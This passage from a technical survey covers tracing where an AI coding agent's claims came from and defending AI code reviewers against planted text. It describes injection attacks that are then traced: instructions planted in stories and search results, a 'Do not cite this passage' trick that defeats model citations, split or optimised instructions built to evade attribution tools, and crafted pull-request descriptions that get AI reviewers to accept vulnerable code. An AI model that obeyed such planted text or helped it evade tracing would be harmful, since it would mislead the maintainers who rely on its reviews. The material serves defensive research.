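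Labels are also too coarse for a reader who wants to know where one claim came from. "Simplifies the upload code" comes from the maintainer's request and "the check is redundant" from the outsider's comment, but one model call produced both, so they get the same label. FIDES can label each field of a tool result separately, but those distinctions are lost once the model writes its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts of a model's context to label and track separately as an open challenge.

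The isolated model in FIDES could partly solve this problem. If the planner used it to extract the claim about the check from the outsider's comment, the answer would carry the labels of the planner's query and that comment, but not those of the other thirty-nine. The software could then insert the answer into the description as a sentence with its own label. This would work only for claims that the planner queried separately, and Costa and colleagues did not test it.

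A blunter remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the agent. GitHub does this for automated workflows with a gateway that looks up who wrote each issue, pull request or comment, removes whatever falls below a set trust level, and logs what it removed. The levels run from "merged" through "approved" and "unapproved" to "none". GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a component with knowledge of GitHub assigns these levels. A collaborator's review comment, for example, gets "approved". Public repositories require "approved" by default, and that setting would have kept the outsider's comment from the agent.

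It would also have missed every useful bug report from a stranger. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the workflow lowers the threshold to "unapproved" so that the agent can read issues from newcomers. That would presumably let the agent read the remark about the filename check too. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* assigns an integrity level to each workflow run, based on its filter settings. A reader can learn from that level what kind of text the agent was allowed to read, but not whether a given sentence is based on any such text.

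### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to shrink the label by dropping inputs the answer did not need. Their system first answers the question with all the documents. Then it picks a better label, such as "trusted", keeps only the documents that qualify for it, and measures how likely the model finds the same answer with just those. The better label is acceptable if

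> U(answer, all documents) − U(answer, kept documents) ≤ λ

where U is a score that is higher when the model finds the answer more likely (formally, negative perplexity) and λ is the loss the developer will tolerate. Finally, the system discards the original answer, runs the model again on the kept documents alone, and returns the new answer with the better label.

Siddiqui and colleagues built this in two ways. The prompt-based version puts the documents in the prompt as usual and runs the model again to score the answer for each candidate label. The other version uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which blends two predictions of the next word, one from a model that doesn't see the documents and one from a look-up of similar passages in them. Testing a smaller set of documents only requires repeating the look-up, which takes little compute.

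The prompt-based version achieved the headline result, a better label in more than 85% of cases, on a small test. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 40 chats in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. In 20, the answer required the untrusted document, so no better label was possible. Of the other 20, the system improved the label in 17 with the smaller Llama-2 model and 19 with the larger. On questions about pairs of news articles, it found the better label in only 57% of the improvable cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

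The baseline was to ask the model which documents had influenced it, much as a developer asks for citations. On the chats, asking the larger model improved the label in 16 of the 20 cases. Asking did far worse on a test with named sources, where each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, and the system had to find every minimal combination of documents that was enough for the answer. The prompt-based version got this exactly right 86% of the time and the nearest-neighbour version 53 to 58%, compared with 2 to 13% for asking the model. The test demands more of the baseline than citations normally require, and Llama-2 is long out of date. Still, the results suggest that a test outside the model is more reliable than the model's own account.

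Named sources help a reviewer most, but they also take the most model calls to narrow down. The system has one smaller set of documents to try when there are two labels, but 16,384 possible sets when there are 14 separately labelled documents. In the worst case, the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of labels.

### The guarantee given up

Under the plain rule, anything in the prompt that can shape the output appears in the label. Siddiqui and colleagues keep this property for the answer they return, because the second run excludes the dropped documents. An untrusted document can still affect whether the system narrows the label, but it cannot add words to the new answer. They discard the original answer, with no assurance that the replacement is as good.

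A developer who skipped the second run and put the narrower label on the original answer would lose the guarantee. On the news questions, 23% of the labels that the smaller model improved left out a source that the answer had needed. Skipping the rerun would be tempting with a coding agent, because the rerun repeats the whole task without the outsider's comment. But if the agent kept the filename check this time, the comment was probably the reason it had removed the check before.

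A subtler problem arises when the comment and the library's documentation agree. The system will find that the documentation is enough, drop the comment, and label the result as trusted. That label is accurate for a regenerated description, but it would be wrong as a history of why the agent removed the check. Siddiqui and colleagues treat this behaviour as useful, because a trusted person can endorse an untrusted claim by repeating it. But the claim would also be labelled as trusted if a maintainer replied "fine, the check is redundant, then" without testing anything.

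Xu and colleagues drop the second run and accept a small error rate. Their tool, Sightline, processes a recorded call once and predicts which inputs the model used from how much attention it paid to each while writing. They used labelled examples to set the threshold so that the tool would miss about 1% of real influences, and at that setting it removed 44 to 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the excess labels and let no attack through. The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the examples, so it may not hold for an outsider trying to evade the tool, whose comments need not resemble them.

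### Completed tasks and human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues think that earlier tests overstated how much labels hinder an agent. Those tests stopped a labelled agent whenever a check failed, but let the unprotected agent take any action. Products such as GitHub Copilot instead ask a person to approve consequential actions. If every agent can ask for approval, labels have an advantage because a labelled agent needs it only for calls that fail a check.

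They reran AgentDojo on that basis. The results for GPT-5 are below, with approvals totaled across all completed tasks. "Basic" requires approval before every consequential action, and Prudentia is their extension of FIDES.

| Agent | Tasks completed with approvals | Tasks completed with none | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
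| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

So labels need not reduce the number of tasks completed, as long as someone is there to approve the calls that the checks would block. Kolluri and colleagues ran their tests without such a person. They counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would grant it, so their results leave out delays, mistakes and the habit of clicking "yes".

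Prudentia reduces the number of approvals needed by telling the model about the labels and policies and by requiring it to justify opening a variable before doing so, but the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without help. It also makes the prompts longer. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

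Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, which the software then relabels as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This is a sensible security measure, but it destroys provenance. If the maintainer, in a hurry, endorses the whole issue thread, the outsider's comment and the description that repeats it both become trusted, although nobody has tested the library. To keep the history, the software would have to record the endorsement next to the outside account's name instead of overwriting the label.

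## Working out the source after the output is written

Citations and input labels have to be in place before an agent runs. Suppose the project in the filename example used neither, and six weeks after the merge a maintainer wants to know where "the check is redundant" came from. If somebody saved what the agent read and wrote, an analyst can still compare the description with each comment, or rerun the model without the outsider's comment and see whether the sentence disappears.

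An analyst can look for a sentence's source after the output is written even if the model cited nothing or cited the wrong page. Any citation the model did give can be checked like any other claim. The analyst also chooses which sentences to investigate, so they can use ten minutes of computing time on one suspicious sentence, while a live system has to label thousands without slowing the agent down. The analyst needs a complete log of what the agent read.

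An analyst can ask which source contains and supports a claim, or which source caused the model to write it. The answers differ if a comment and a library's documentation both contain the claim but the model relied only on the comment. Comparing texts answers only the first question, so it cannot reveal post-rationalisation, where the model cites a source that supports the claim but that it did not use.

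### Matching a claim to its source

ProvenanceGuard, which Alvarez and colleagues published in June 2026, matches claims to sources for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It takes the finished answer and every tool output, each with its own identifier, and works in four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into single claims. It keeps numbers, dates and names as they are, along with any source the answer states, such as "according to the documentation".
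2. A router picks the likeliest source for each claim. It turns texts into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and chooses the source whose average vector is closest to the claim's.
3. A small language model judges whether that source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier combines this verdict with other signals, such as shared words and missing numbers, into a probability that the source supports the claim. Anything below 0.65 fails.
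4. If the claim passes, the software compares the source the answer stated with the one the router picked.

Suppose the agent had written "According to the library's documentation, the check is redundant", when only the comment contained that claim. The router should pick the comment, the support test should pass, and the last step should flag that the sentence names the wrong source. A checker that pools all the sources would find support in the comment and approve the sentence.

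Alvarez and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of a medical agent that reads patient charts and searches the research literature. They used 361 held-out claims, which language models had labelled and human experts had reviewed. ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked (recall 0.993), but also 67 of the 222 sound ones (precision 0.673). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.802. MiniCheck, an existing checker that pools its sources, scored 0.783, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the sources apart therefore did little for blocking, but it let the tool identify a source, and the tool identified the right one for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one. No claim had more than two candidate sources, which makes that figure less impressive.

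None of the held-out claims was credited to the wrong source, so Alvarez and colleagues made 50 such claims by switching a fact's attribution from the chart to the literature or vice versa. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50. But the swaps were explicit, nobody had tried to hide them, and a patient's chart is easy to tell apart from a journal abstract.

It did much worse when many of the candidate sources were similar. On a harder set of 263 claims, where the candidates included charts of other patients with related conditions, it still blocked well (F1 0.846) but named the right source only 50.3% of the time. It got both the source and the relation (whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither) right for 22.9% of these claims, compared with 68.1% of the easier ones. When the wrong candidate was a chart on the same topic, it got both right only 12.7% of the time. Models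 trained specifically for the task reached 47.8%, though on a version of the test that counts cases differently.

An issue thread looks more like the harder set. Forty comments about the same upload code will have similar vectors, and several may mention the filename check. ProvenanceGuard also compares families of sources, such as "chart" and "literature", instead of individual documents. It could detect a comment credited to the documentation, but it would miss the outsider's claim being credited to a maintainer in the same thread, because both would count as issue comments. To detect that, a developer would have to define a separate family for each account, or at least for outsiders and maintainers.

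The original description, "The check is redundant", states no source. When a claim has no stated source, ProvenanceGuard's setup for its medical agent by default attributes facts about a patient to the chart and general findings to the literature, and marks anything ambiguous as unavailable. ProvenanceGuard could hardly flag our description as misattributed, but the source its router picks might still help the maintainer decide which comment to read first.

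ProvenanceGuard can also repair an answer it has blocked, by correcting the attribution or rewriting the claim from the evidence, and then recheck it. It blocked 173 of the 281 full answers, and all 173 passed after repair. In 144 of them, the last repair step replaced whatever was still unverified with a cautious statement that made no claim. The equivalent for our pull request would be to delete the sentence about redundancy and leave the code change as it was.

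### Removing a passage to see what changes

To look for a cause, the analyst can take one passage out of the prompt and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same output. The result is the passage's leave-one-out score:

> score(passage) = P(output | whole prompt) − P(output | prompt without the passage)

The analyst gives the model the original sentence and reads off the probability it assigns to those words, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. Siddiqui and colleagues' method for narrowing labels relies on a similar comparison.

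In an invented example with two versions, an agent writes "The check is redundant". In the first version, the agent read only the issue thread. In the second, it also read the library's documentation, which contains the same claim.

| Removed from the prompt | Probability, thread only | Score | Probability, thread and documentation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | | 0.62 | |
| Outsider's comment | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
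| Maintainer's opening post | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Documentation | | | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Comment and documentation | | | 0.05 | 0.57 |

When the prompt contains only the thread, the comment's score stands out. Once the documentation is added, removing either the comment or the documentation changes the output little because the other is still there, so both score close to zero. The opening post, which doesn't mention the check, then has the highest score of any single text. The analyst can see that the output depends on the comment and the documentation only by removing both together.

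Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tested leave-one-out scoring by planting five malicious texts in long documents and in search results. Each text could usually produce the attacker's answer by itself. Only 17% to 34% of the five highest-scoring passages were malicious, depending on the dataset.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a passage adds to the probability over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the comment and the documentation can enter in two orders. The comment raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60 when it enters first, and from 0.58 to 0.62 when it enters second. The average of these increases, 0.55 and 0.04, is 0.295. The same calculation for the documentation gives 0.275, so both now show up as causes.

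This calculation is slow. Forty comments can be added in more orders than any computer could try, so software samples a few. Even with 20 sampled orders, the calculation took over an hour per output on stories of about 18,000 words.

### TracLLM and AttnTrace

TracLLM reduces the computation needed by searching in groups. To narrow a thread of 40 comments to five likely sources, it would begin with eight groups of five comments. It scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half, and repeats until five single comments remain. This takes at most four rounds.

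Wang and colleagues also changed the scoring. A passage that matters only in combination with another adds little in many of the sampled orders, so they average just the largest 20% of its contributions. They then take the highest of three scores: this modified Shapley value, the leave-one-out score, and the probability of the output when the passage is the only one in the prompt.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a faster method from much of the same group, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each output token draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights over a whole passage works less well, because a few tokens, often full stops, carry most of the useful signal, and because passages with the same content split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest token weights in each passage, and repeats the measurement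 on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages. In our example, about 60% of the samples that contain the comment would not contain the documentation, so the two would not split the attention in those samples.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on two of the six datasets. Precision is the share of the five chosen passages that were malicious.

| Method | Instructions planted in stories: precision | Seconds | False documents in search results: precision | Seconds |
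|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 25% | 3 | 68% | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 21% | 464 | 27% | 27 |
| One passage at a time | 95% | 5 | 77% | 2 |
| TracLLM | 96% | 645 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 44 | 95% | 8 |

Giving the model one passage at a time takes little computation, and it did well because each planted text worked alone. When Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that worked only together, this method found 14% of them in one test and 36% in another, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on such pairs. The filename check is probably a similar case, because the agent acted on the maintainer's request and the outsider's comment together.

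There is also a proof that TracLLM with exact Shapley values will find the responsible texts if it returns enough passages and either the output requires all of those texts or any one of them is enough. In our documentation example, neither is true, because the agent needs the maintainer's request plus either the comment or the documentation.

High attention to a passage is weaker evidence that it caused the output than a change in the output when it is removed, so it helps to remove the suspected passages and run the model again. In one such test, Wang and colleagues removed the five passages AttnTrace had picked in each case, and the success rate of a planted instruction fell from 77% to 1%. This doesn't prove that every removed passage mattered, since the five included some that hadn't contributed.

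These tests also bear on whether to trust a model's own citations. On one set of questions with false documents, 88% of the citations given by GPT-4o, a stronger model than Llama, were correct. That fell to 50% after Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to the false documents. An outsider could put the same sentence in an issue comment.

Companies that sell closed models do not usually expose attention weights, so AttnTrace feeds the closed model's output to Llama-3.1-8B and measures Llama's attention instead. For outputs from GPT-5, this recovered 92% of the planted instructions and 97% of the false documents. In these tests, though, the planted text would sway almost any model. If GPT-5 was influenced by a hint that Llama would have ignored, Llama's attention might not show that.

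### Attempts to hide the source

An attacker who knows about these tools will try to influence the output without being traced. Wang and colleagues tried two such attacks on AttnTrace for the 2026 version of their paper. In the first, they used an optimisation program to search for extra words that would lower the attention a malicious text received while keeping it effective. The text still succeeded in at least 94% of cases, but AttnTrace found it every time. This result is encouraging but far from a guarantee, because the attack used one optimisation method on one small model.

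The second attack split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a document. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces when it returned five passages, and 88% to 98% when it returned ten, but more than half of the ten contained no part of the instruction. GPT-4o-mini, the model under attack, tended to resist the attack, so the researchers had to remove the user's request from the prompt for the test.

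They also compared AttnTrace with two more specialised tools from 2026. PromptLocate looks for injected instructions, but on long documents about 93% of the tokens it marked were not part of one. It would be of little use for the filename check anyway, because the outsider's comment contains no instruction. RAGOrigin traces false documents in retrieval systems. It did about as well as AttnTrace on ordinary attacks but poorly on split ones, because it scores each text separately. Both comparisons come from the group promoting the rival method.

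A false claim might be easier to split across comments than an instruction. One account could write that the library "validates its inputs", and another could write a week later that "filenames are inputs too". Together the comments imply that the library validates filenames, but neither says so, and each is defensible by itself. A tool that handles joint causes could still identify both comments, but the analyst would have to see why they belong together.

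### Following influence through a whole run

TracLLM and AttnTrace examine one prompt and one output, but an agent's run is a long chain of them. Suppose the agent read the outsider's comment, noted at step 12 that "the filename check looks redundant", and wrote the description at step 60. The final prompt contains both the comment and the note. If the analyst removes only the comment, the note remains, so the comment gets a low leave-one-out score even though the note came from it.

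NeuroTaint, the tracker in *Ghost in the Agent* (April 2026), is meant to trace outside text through an agent's tool calls and memory. The developer lists which tools bring in outside text and which take consequential actions, such as sending an email or opening a pull request. As the agent runs, NeuroTaint builds a graph that links each tool call to the outside texts that influenced it. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves a record of its sources too, and restores that record when the agent retrieves the memory. In one test, an agent stored a confidential revenue forecast and used it in a report in a session set three days later, and the graph linked the two sessions.

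At each consequential call, NeuroTaint first looks for the outside text in the content of the call. It tries four kinds of match, from the strictest to the loosest:

- a random marker that it had added to the outside text when the agent fetched it
- a shared run of characters, allowing for gaps
- a similar meaning, measured with vectors as in ProvenanceGuard
- a similar meaning between the call and one part of a long document

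If none of these succeeds, it checks whether the outside text influenced the decision itself. It gives a judging model the agent's history with that text replaced by something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. This step can catch a poisoned search result that leads an agent to send data to a stranger's server, even if the data contains none of the result's wording.

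The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and in half of them outside text is supposed to reach or influence a consequential call. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. FIDES, the labelling system from the previous section, had an F1 of 0.522. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the same team built both NeuroTaint and the test set, and because FIDES is designed to stop forbidden flows as they happen, not to reconstruct them. On two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, the two systems scored almost the same.

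NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases in which the influence ran only through a decision. Most of its 13 misses overall came after repeated paraphrasing or a long path through memory. Most of its 16 false alarms involved text that merely shared a topic with the source, or facts the model had learned in training. False alarms of the second kind could easily occur with the filename check. A coding model may have learned from its training data that a popular library rejects unsafe names, and its description would then resemble the comment without depending on it.

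The judging model only predicts what the agent would have done. Nobody reruns the agent, and the confidence score is the judge's own estimate. NeuroTaint also replaces sources one at a time, so this step has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If the comment and the documentation would each have led the agent to remove the check, a competent judge will predict that the agent would still have acted after each replacement, and NeuroTaint will report neither source.

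It is also hard to tell how well NeuroTaint works with stronger agents. Its recall fell to 0.547 when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the model used for the main results. *Ghost in the Agent* attributes this to stronger models refusing suspicious steps, so that the outside text never reaches a consequential call. That is plausible, but the test set fixes the right answer for each scenario in advance, so a run in which nothing happened counts as a miss. The recall figure therefore combines attacks that failed with attacks that NeuroTaint overlooked.

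Checking adds only a quarter of a second per run on average, and each question to the judge takes about 457 tokens. But the recording has to start before the agent does, because the random markers and the links through memory must be in place by then. An analyst with only an old transcript would have no markers and would have to rebuild the links by hand.

### What an analyst could prove about the filename check

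None of these papers tests a case quite like the filename check, so the table gives what each method's design suggests it would find.

| What happened | ProvenanceGuard | TracLLM or AttnTrace | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the comment contains the claim, and the description repeats it | The comment is the best match | The comment contributed to the sentence | Text from the comment reached the pull request |
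| The documentation contains the claim too | One of the two, whichever is closer in meaning | Probably both | A match with the comment, whether or not the agent relied on it |
| The description says only "Simplifies the upload code" | No claim about redundancy to match | Possibly the comment, if the analyst traces the code change instead of the description | The comment, if the judge thinks the agent would have acted differently without it |

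In the first case, a match is good practical evidence. If the comment is the only text in the log that mentions redundancy, few maintainers would ask for more evidence before testing the library. However, a match shows only that the agent could have taken the claim from the comment.

In the second case, the analyst could remove the comment and the documentation separately and then together. If the sentence disappears only when both are gone, either text would have been enough to produce it, and further removal can't show which one the agent relied on. The maintainer can still act on this result, since the documentation is a better reason than the comment.

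The third case is the hardest, because the only sign of the claim is a deletion. TracLLM and AttnTrace can in principle trace any output, including an edit to a file, and the tests of both included an agent whose output was a sequence of actions. But the edit may have come many steps after the agent read the comment, with the agent's own notes in between.

The most direct test is to restart the agent just before it reads the thread and run it to the end several times with the comment and several times without. If it removes the check in nine runs out of ten with the comment and in one out of ten without, the comment makes the removal more likely. But the original run could still have been the one in ten that would have removed the check anyway. The test also requires the same model, which the vendor may have changed or retired after six weeks or six months.

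## Withholding or checking the rationale instead of labelling it

A claim may persuade a reader even when it is labelled as an outsider's. A project could instead hide the description from the reviewer, who would then see only that someone had deleted a filename check. Or someone could test the claim before anyone relies on it, by giving the library a filename that points outside the upload folder. The test takes a few minutes, and the source of the claim hardly matters once the library has accepted or rejected the name.

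The argument works best for claims about code, because a code reviewer has the code and can usually run it. A newspaper reader, by contrast, can't inspect the scene of an arrest, so "police said" is about the best a newspaper can offer.

### How much a reassurance changes the verdict

There is little reason to hide a change's description from AI reviewers unless it affects their judgment of the code. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *When AI Agrees Too Much* by showing six models the same source files with different introductions. They used 247 files that contained a publicly recorded vulnerability and 250 in which developers had fixed one. One of the five prompts was neutral. Two suggested that the code was vulnerable, one vaguely and the other by asserting a specific kind of flaw, and two suggested in the same ways that it was secure. The researchers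 ran 14,910 queries in total.

The table compares the neutral prompt with the one asserting that the specific flaw was absent.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "flaw absent" | Fixed files cleared, neutral | Fixed files cleared, "flaw absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
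| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

Every model flagged fewer vulnerable files after the reassurance, though the drop for Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant. A vague suggestion that the code was secure had almost no effect on the two newest models, but it cut Haiku's rate from 68.4% to 14.6%.

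The neutral results are less impressive than they look. Five of the six models also flagged at least 88% of the fixed files, so they were flagging nearly everything. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the reasons the models gave and found that many flags on vulnerable files were about something other than the recorded flaw. For Sonnet 4.5, the reason was correct for 42.4% of these flags under the neutral prompt and 58.5% after the reassurance. That makes it possible to estimate how often the model found the actual flaw:

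> files with the flaw correctly named = files flagged × flags with the correct reason

For Sonnet, this gives about 41% under the neutral prompt (97.4% × 42.4%) and 44% after the reassurance (75.5% × 58.5%). For Opus 4.5, the figures are 52% and 55%. On balance, the flags these two models lost were mistaken. The fall from 97.4% to 75.5% therefore overstates how much real detection Sonnet lost, although a mistaken flag can still protect a project if it makes someone look at the file. GPT-4o-mini did lose real detection, since it named the recorded flaw in only 8 of the 247 files after the reassurance.

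The reassurance was also part of the researchers' own instructions, which a model has more reason to rely on than a stranger's comment. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested context closer to what review tools receive, such as an earlier scan that had marked the code as safe. Across eight models, context mostly changed how often models flagged code. Correct and false flags rose or fell by similar amounts, so the models did not get better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Telling the model to ignore everything except the code did not prevent a simulated attack on a review tool, which favours removing the context over adding a warning to it.

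### Removing the text

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that crafted descriptions also misled two working review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, into accepting changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities. They then removed parts of the text and repeated the reviews. The table shows how many of the harmful changes the tools failed to reject.

| Text the tool could see | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
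|---|---|---|
| A bare statement of which files changed | 1 | 3 |
| Crafted description, commit message and code comments | 17 | 15 |
| Crafted commit message and comments only | 5 | 11 |
| Crafted comments only | 1 | 4 |
| Crafted commit message only | 1 | 4 |
| None of the crafted text | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description, commit message and comments restored detection in every case where the text had made the difference. The tools still accepted four changes, the same four they had accepted with the bare statement. One reintroduced a vulnerability that affects only a discouraged configuration, and the other three got through because of a bug in CodeRabbit. Removing only the description restored detection in 16 of 32 cases. A project that hides the description but leaves the commit message and comments visible therefore gets much less protection, especially with CodeRabbit.

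All 33 changes were harmful, however, so a tool that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment does not show how many honest changes the tools would reject if they couldn't read the explanation. The framing experiment gives some reason to worry about this. In a sample of 240 flags on fixed files under the neutral prompt, 75% were false alarms, and in 40% of the false alarms the model had overlooked a check that was in the code. Those models read single files, though, whereas the review tools could search the whole project.

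### Assurances and alarms

A rationale usually contains specific claims, some true and some false, and hiding all of it loses the true ones too. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models can tell the two apart. They wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, for C and C++ functions. For each risky operation, the analyser lists which checks protect it and what is missing. They then gave models these notes with the code and asked whether each function was safe or vulnerable. The study covers 916 pairs of functions (one vulnerable, one patched), eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits.

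They falsified some of the notes. A false assurance claimed that a missing check existed. One cited line 12 as an index check, but that line contained only `return -1;`. A false alarm claimed that a check added by the patch was missing. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so any difference in the verdicts comes from whether the notes were true.

False assurances cut detection of vulnerable functions by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 11 to 14 points for three others. The other six configurations showed no significant drop, but one of them, qwen-plus, lost 11 points in a later test on new functions. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. Deepseek-chat cleared 67% of patched functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because an alarm directed it to the right operation, where it found the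 check. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

A model that flags nearly everything has little room to move further towards "vulnerable", which makes accuracy a poor measure of how much it relies on the notes. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note shifted verdicts towards its own claim:

> assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions
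>
> alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for patched functions
>
> asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero means the model follows both kinds equally. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they recorded a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06, and the mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24; the figures are rounded separately). Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry. Liu and Gao kept the prediction private until they had the data, so no outsider can confirm when they wrote it down.

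These models were least likely to check assurances, such as "The check is redundant." The main problem seems to be that they did not check such claims. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

### Eight ways to present a note

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes so that a model would rely less on false ones. The table gives the percentage-point change in deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances.

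| Presentation | Change |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11, not significant |
| Remove all assurances and keep the alarms | No effect |
| Reword each assurance as something to verify | +18, but only +8 on new functions, not significant |
| Print the cited line of code beside the note | No effect |
| Check each claim separately and withhold the refuted ones | +6 |
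| Check each claim separately and show the refuted ones as refuted | +13, then +12 in a final test |
| Review the code first, then show the notes | +5 |
| Review the code first, then show separately checked notes | +6 |

Liu and Gao use "provenance" differently, as the name for their fourth presentation, which printed the line of code a note relied on. This is closer to a citation that includes the quotation. It had no effect on false assurances, even though the printed line contradicted the note, which suggests that any label that leaves the checking to an AI reader may also fail. The result provides little evidence about labels that name an outside account, because every note came from the same analyser, so the source gave no reason to trust one note less than another. Experiments that change only the named source, covered in a later section, test such labels better.

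Separate checking takes two calls. The first gives the model the function and a numbered list of claims. For each claim, the model has to quote the deciding line of code and answer "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear". The second call is the review itself. The model sees the confirmed claims as usual, the unclear ones marked as not confirmed by the code, and the refuted ones in a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

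Liu and Gao chose this version in advance for a single test on 300 new pairs. It clearly helped deepseek-chat, whose accuracy on vulnerable functions rose from 54% to 66% with false assurances and did not change with true notes. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84% on vulnerable functions with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but both changes could be chance.

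Hiding refuted claims gained about half as much as listing them as refuted, although Liu and Gao did not test that difference directly. Removing every assurance did not help against false ones and, when the notes were true, lowered deepseek-chat's detection by 10 points. The most effective presentation was a kind of label that records the result of a check instead of the name of a source.

The claim that the filename check is redundant would be harder to verify. A model could refute each of Liu and Gao's false notes by reading one function, usually of no more than 150 lines, but this claim depends on what a library does. A model that sees only the upload code would have to answer "unclear", which would tell the reviewer that the claim is unconfirmed. The labelled description already provides about as much information by stating that nobody has verified the claim. To do better, the checking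 agent would need to read the library's code or run it with a bad filename.

### When false comments had no effect

Reviewers may not always need this protection. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and gave eight models several versions of each that differed only in their comments. In the main test, the comments included a false claim that a security review had approved the code and an instruction not to flag it. Detection rates did not change significantly for any model. They fell from 95.0% to 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93.0% to 91.9% for GPT-5.2, and rose from 89.0% to 93.0% for DeepSeek Chat.

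With 100 programs, the test could have missed an effect of a few points, but a drop of 20 points would have been obvious. Thornton used a fixed set of comments, which are easier to resist than comments an attacker adapts to the model. The programs were also short, typically 15 to 60 lines, and the commercial models found about nine in ten of the flaws when there were no comments.

Both studies tested DeepSeek's model, though perhaps in different versions. Without any notes, it found 89% of Thornton's flaws but only 45% of Liu and Gao's, which came from real projects. False claims reduced its detection only in Liu and Gao's study. A model may be able to disregard a comment denying a flaw it sees easily, but such a comment could decide the verdict when the model is unsure. If so, better models would be safer mainly because they find more code easy to assess. This explanation is a guess, since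 the studies differ in other ways, including the programming languages and the wording of the false claims.

### What the reviewer loses

Without the rationale, a reviewer cannot judge intent. The deletion of the filename check might be a mistake, a deliberate decision to drop the protection, or part of moving the check elsewhere. The code change looks much the same in each case, unless the check reappears in another file.

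Human reviewers value this information. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, surveyed 64 developers, who valued statements of purpose and explanations of the code for preserving the reasons for a change and its history. They also analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. A statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted, which no reviewer could work out from the code, best predicted acceptance. The pull requests come from an archive that ends in 2019, before AI reviewers were common, so the results apply to human reviewers.

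Reviewers can work without a description when they have to. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite earlier research in which 34% of pull requests had none, but they also found that descriptions were more common for complex changes, where a reviewer is likely to need one most. A project can reduce the loss by hiding the rationale only from the AI reviewer and keeping it on record for the maintainer and any later auditor.

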